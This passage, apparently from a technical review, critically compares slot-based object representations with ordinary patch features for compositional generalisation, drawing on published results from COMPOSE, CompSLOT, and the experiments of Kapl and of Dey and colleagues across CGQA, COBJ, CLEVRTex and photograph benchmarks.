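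| Learner | Ordinary test | New pairs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPrompt | 46.8 → 48.5 | 73.9 → 75.1 | 2.5 → 2.0 |
| ADAM + adapter | 41.9 → 49.5 | 63.4 → 68.5 | 2.8 → 2.7 |
| RanPAC | 65.8 → 66.8 | 74.9 → 75.8 | 0.4 → −0.2 |
| EASE | 47.7 → 49.3 | 74.9 → 78.3 | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| CoFiMA | 65.1 → 66.2 | 83.1 → 84.5 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| FOSTER | 60.9 → 66.3 | 86.9 → 87.6 | 2.9 → 2.1 |
| DER | 52.0 → 54.9 | 87.7 → 86.6 | 2.3 → 2.0 |
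| MEMO | 56.6 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 79.7 | 2.3 → 2.7 |

All eight learners improved on the ordinary test, and seven improved on new pairs. On average, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on new pairs and 1.5 on seen ones, so the gap between them narrowed only from 1.9 points to 1.8. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains to better compositional generalisation, but these figures fit a simpler explanation, that the features improved slightly overall.

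The gains seem to come from the slots, not the extra weights. Enlarging RanPAC by the same amount without slots gave 65.1% on the ordinary test, no better than before. Choosing the right slots also matters. Averaging all ten slots and dropping the loss that pulls a class together reduced RanPAC's score to 58.2%, well below its score with no add-on.

On COBJ, ordinary accuracy rose for all six learners, with gains from 0.1 points (CoFiMA) to 4.4 points (ADAM + adapter). On $H_n$, the combined score for new combinations, only ADAM + adapter (57.8 to 61.6) and FOSTER (62.8 to 63.7) improved by more than the margin of error. Liao and colleagues don't report seen and new combinations separately for COBJ, so readers can't calculate the gap between them.

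### COMPOSE: train on the whole, match the parts

*Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* introduces COMPOSE, which keeps the slots at test time. Its DINOv2 backbone and a slot attention module trained on COCO photographs stay frozen. Training adjusts only a router, which weights each slot, and a linear projection that is the same for every slot.

Given a few examples of a class, COMPOSE can compare a picture with the class in two ways. It can add up the picture's slots, using the router's weights, and compare the sum with the class average. It can also match parts by finding the most similar slot in the class examples for each slot in the picture, doing the same in the other direction, and averaging the similarities. Part matching seems like the natural choice for new combinations, since a shirt on grass can match a shirt from one example and grass from another.

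COMPOSE's designers argue that part matching does harm if it is used in training, because of how each score changes the slots. Let $y_k$ be the projected slot $k$, $z_k$ the same vector scaled to length 1, $\omega_k$ the slot's weight, $u=\sum_k\omega_k y_k$ the sum, $e=u/\lVert u\rVert$, and $c$ the class average. Write $P_a(b)$ for the part of $b$ at right angles to $a$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{whole}}}{\partial y_k} = \frac{\omega_k}{\lVert u\rVert}\,P_e(c), \qquad \frac{\partial s_{\text{parts}}}{\partial y_k} = \frac{1}{K\lVert y_k\rVert}\,P_{z_k}(m_k)$$

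where $m_k$ is the best match for slot $k$. (The formula for parts covers the direction from picture to examples.) With the whole-image score, every slot gets a push in the same direction, and only the size differs. With part matching, each slot gets a push towards its own nearest match. Over many rounds, the argument goes, the slots become too closely fitted to the training objects to match anything unfamiliar. COMPOSE therefore trains on the whole-image score alone and matches parts only at test time, when no weights change. The test score is a blend, 70% parts and 30% whole.

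The algebra is correct, but the appendix also describes individual slots taking on fixed roles, such as one for a dog's head. That can't happen here, because the slot attention is frozen and its slots are interchangeable. If anything over-specialises, it must be the shared projection or the router.

The ablations on CGQA show what the choice of training score does (accuracy in percent, with ten examples per class).

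| Version | Seen pairs | New pairs | Gap (points) | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSE | 91.20 | 90.17 | 1.03 | 93.46 |
| Part matching in training as well | 93.20 | 92.20 | 1.00 | 90.77 |
| Whole image only at test | 90.27 | 88.65 | 1.62 | 90.85 |
| Parts only at test | 83.92 | 82.80 | 1.12 | 90.76 |
| Slots taken from the GRU | 87.30 | 86.23 | 1.07 | 90.50 |

Part matching in training costs 2.7 points on unseen objects, as the argument predicts. But it adds 2.0 points on new pairs of familiar objects, and the same trade-off appears with three other backbones. The paper treats unseen objects as its main measure, and its headline is the 93.46. For someone who wants to recognise grass with a shirt after training on both, the version it warns against is the better one on CGQA. (On COBJ the two versions are within half a point of each other on new combinations.)

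Removing part matching at test time lowers performance on new pairs by 1.5 points, while removing the whole-image score lowers it by 7.4 points.

The last row concerns what a slot should contain. COMPOSE discards the GRU's output vector and keeps only the attention weights, which it uses to average the original DINOv2 patch features. This raised accuracy on new pairs by about four points. It also raised slot purity, the share of slots that give most of their attention to a single kind of object, from 77% to 90% on COCO photographs.

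COMPOSE depends heavily on its backbone. Its accuracy on new pairs was 90% with DINOv2, but between 84% and 85% with DINOv1, iBOT and OpenCLIP. The COMPOSE paper also reports that transformers trained on class labels produce poor slots, because their patches don't cluster by object. CompSLOT's main results use that kind of transformer, which might explain its modest gains, although switching to a DINO backbone raised $H_n$ only from 79.8 to 80.4.

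### How the scores compare with simpler methods

All the methods in the next table start from the same DINOv2 model, and only CoFiMA fine-tunes it. The first two methods involve no training and compare a picture's features with the average of the class examples.

| Method | CGQA seen | CGQA new | CGQA unseen objects | CGQA $H_a$ | COBJ seen | COBJ new | COBJ $H_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
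| DINOv2 prototypes | 61.88 | 60.82 | 83.28 | 67.41 | 56.09 | 66.93 | 63.56 |
| SimpleShot | 67.59 | 66.50 | 86.79 | 75.13 | 61.31 | 72.72 | 67.64 |
| EASE | 91.78 | 90.12 | 91.21 | 92.06 | 80.51 | 83.66 | 80.85 |
| CoFiMA | 95.41 | 94.04 | 91.97 | 94.74 | 79.57 | 77.12 | 75.69 |
| COMPOSE | 91.20 | 90.17 | 93.46 | 92.42 | 76.07 | 81.38 | 77.31 |

On CGQA, COMPOSE leads only on unseen objects, where frozen features with no training already reach 83% to 87%. DINOv2 had seen such objects in pretraining, so these scores are weak evidence about composition. CoFiMA has the best overall score, 94.74 against 92.42 for COMPOSE, and is nearly four points better on new pairs. However, it takes about four hours to train, compared with five minutes for COMPOSE, and it forgets more. Its accuracy on the first task fell by 11.5 points over the sequence, against 7.6 for COMPOSE. EASE, which has no slots,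 matches COMPOSE on new pairs. The scores for EASE and CoFiMA come from a single training run each.

The paper attributes a gain of 11.5 points on unseen objects to the division into slots alone. This is the difference between COMPOSE's whole-image version (90.85) and a meta-trained network without slots (79.32). But the networks differ in other ways too, including a penalty against redundant features that adds 5.3 points on the same test. The network without slots is also a weak baseline, because it scores below the untrained prototypes, so training evidently made it worse.

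The gaps on CGQA are small, at 1.0 point for COMPOSE, 1.4 for CoFiMA and 1.7 for EASE. The untrained prototypes have a gap of 1.1 points, so COMPOSE's training did not measurably widen it. However, CoFiMA and EASE have gaps almost as small without using slots.

On COBJ, nearly every method scores higher on new combinations than on seen ones, and the untrained prototypes do so by 10.8 points. The new combinations must therefore be easier for DINOv2. A tester can correct for this by measuring how much each method improved on the prototypes. COMPOSE gained 20.0 points on seen combinations and 14.5 on new ones, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap is 7.7 points for EASE and 13.3 for CoFiMA. COMPOSE has the smallest gap, but partly because it learned less. EASE scores higher on both seen and new combinations, and overall (80.85 against 77.31). Even on unseen objects, COMPOSE (88.32) scores slightly lower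 than the untrained prototypes (88.80).

The COMPOSE paper lists scores for eight older learners with an ImageNet-21K backbone under the learners' original names, but Liao and colleagues obtained those scores with CompSLOT added. This makes it easy to misread the published tables when comparing COMPOSE with CompSLOT.

### When slots beat ordinary features

The benchmark scores reflect many choices besides the use of slots. Kapl and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison, in which a model answers questions about rendered scenes of three to six objects. The training sets covered progressively smaller shares of the possible objects, as described earlier, but always contained 40,000 images, so only the variety changed.

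One version of the model receives DINOv2's 256 patch vectors. Another receives seven slots, which a slot attention module extracts from the same patches. A transformer with two or five layers, called the reader here, takes these vectors and the question and chooses an answer. The table gives percent accuracy on scenes made of held-out objects, written as patches/slots.

| Dataset and reader | High variety | Medium | Low |
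|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, 2 layers | 69.5 / 76.5 | 58.8 / 71.1 | 50.0 / 55.6 |
| CLEVRTex, 5 layers | 85.4 / 82.5 | 70.3 / 73.3 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, 2 layers | 60.9 / 60.6 | 57.0 / 58.6 | 49.7 / 50.9 |
| Super-CLEVR, 5 layers | 68.1 / 64.6 | 63.0 / 60.8 | 51.7 / 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, 2 layers | 57.5 / 58.5 | 53.6 / 54.7 | 51.4 / 53.0 |
| MOVi-C, 5 layers | 60.0 / 59.2 | 56.0 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 54.0 |

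With the small reader, slots beat patches in eight of nine cases, by up to 12.3 points. With the large reader, patches do better when training is varied, and the two are nearly equal when it is not. Slots also need less data and computation. On the varied version of MOVi-C, patches outperformed slots only with the large reader and all 40,000 images. On Super-CLEVR, patches needed one and a half times the computation to match slots, and three times to lead by 3.5 points.

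Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better whenever variety, data or computation is limited. The evidence for low variety alone is weak, because the advantage of slots with the large reader is at most 0.4 points. Variety matters far more than the choice of features. On CLEVRTex with the large reader, going from high to low variety lowered the score by 30 points for patches and 27 for slots.

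To test whether the advantage comes merely from giving the reader fewer vectors, Kapl and colleagues compressed the patches to seven vectors in two other ways. Clustering did much worse than slots, and a learned attention layer did somewhat worse in almost every case. The way slots compress therefore seems to matter. But the researchers trained each slot module on images from the same synthetic world while keeping DINOv2 frozen, so some of the benefit may come from that training.

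A further control shows a limit on what any method of separating objects can achieve. Kapl and colleagues gave the reader model the true properties of every object, which amounts to perfect separation and recognition. On CLEVRTex scenes of held-out objects, the reader was almost always right after varied training but barely reached 80% when training variety was low. The remaining errors come from the reader itself, which learned to handle only the property combinations it saw in training.

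### Photographs

Kapl and colleagues used only synthetic scenes. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared slots and patches on photographs. They connected each to a pretrained language model and trained the result to answer questions. Patches were usually better, often by a wide margin. With the language model Vicuna-7B and DINOv2 features, patches scored 63.1% on GQA questions, while three slot methods scored about 57%. On a test of locating a described object, patches scored 67.4 and the best slot method scored 45.1.

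The gap between patches and slots widened with larger language models. Two of the three slot methods built on DINOv2 beat patches by up to 2.4 points on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, when paired with the smallest language model, but patches still scored higher on the other tests. This is consistent with Kapl and colleagues' finding that slots mainly help small readers.

Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 didn't solve the problem. It raised the scores of one method, FT-DINO, by only about one point on two of the question-answering tests. A simple classifier named the object correctly 61% of the time from the average of the DINOv2 patches inside each slot's region, and 49% of the time from the slot vector itself. COMPOSE's designers independently found the same advantage for averaging. For another method, DINOSAUR, the two were equal, so the slot vector's disadvantage depends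 on how the slots were trained.

Dey and colleagues also argue that patches group objects better than slots do. On small objects, a probe that judges whether two patches belong to the same object was right 79% of the time, against 70% for FT-DINO's slots, though the slots did better on large objects. The comparison gives the patches an advantage because the probe learned from labelled object outlines, which the slots did not have.

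Separation can still help in photographs when it leaves the features intact. Dey and colleagues used an object detector to find the objects a question mentions and blacked out everything else. Removing the interference from other objects raised two vision-language models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present, from 80.5% to 81.7% in one and from 78.7% to 81.9% in the other. None of these tests holds out combinations, however, so they measure how much slots lose on photographs in general, not whether they lose less on new combinations.
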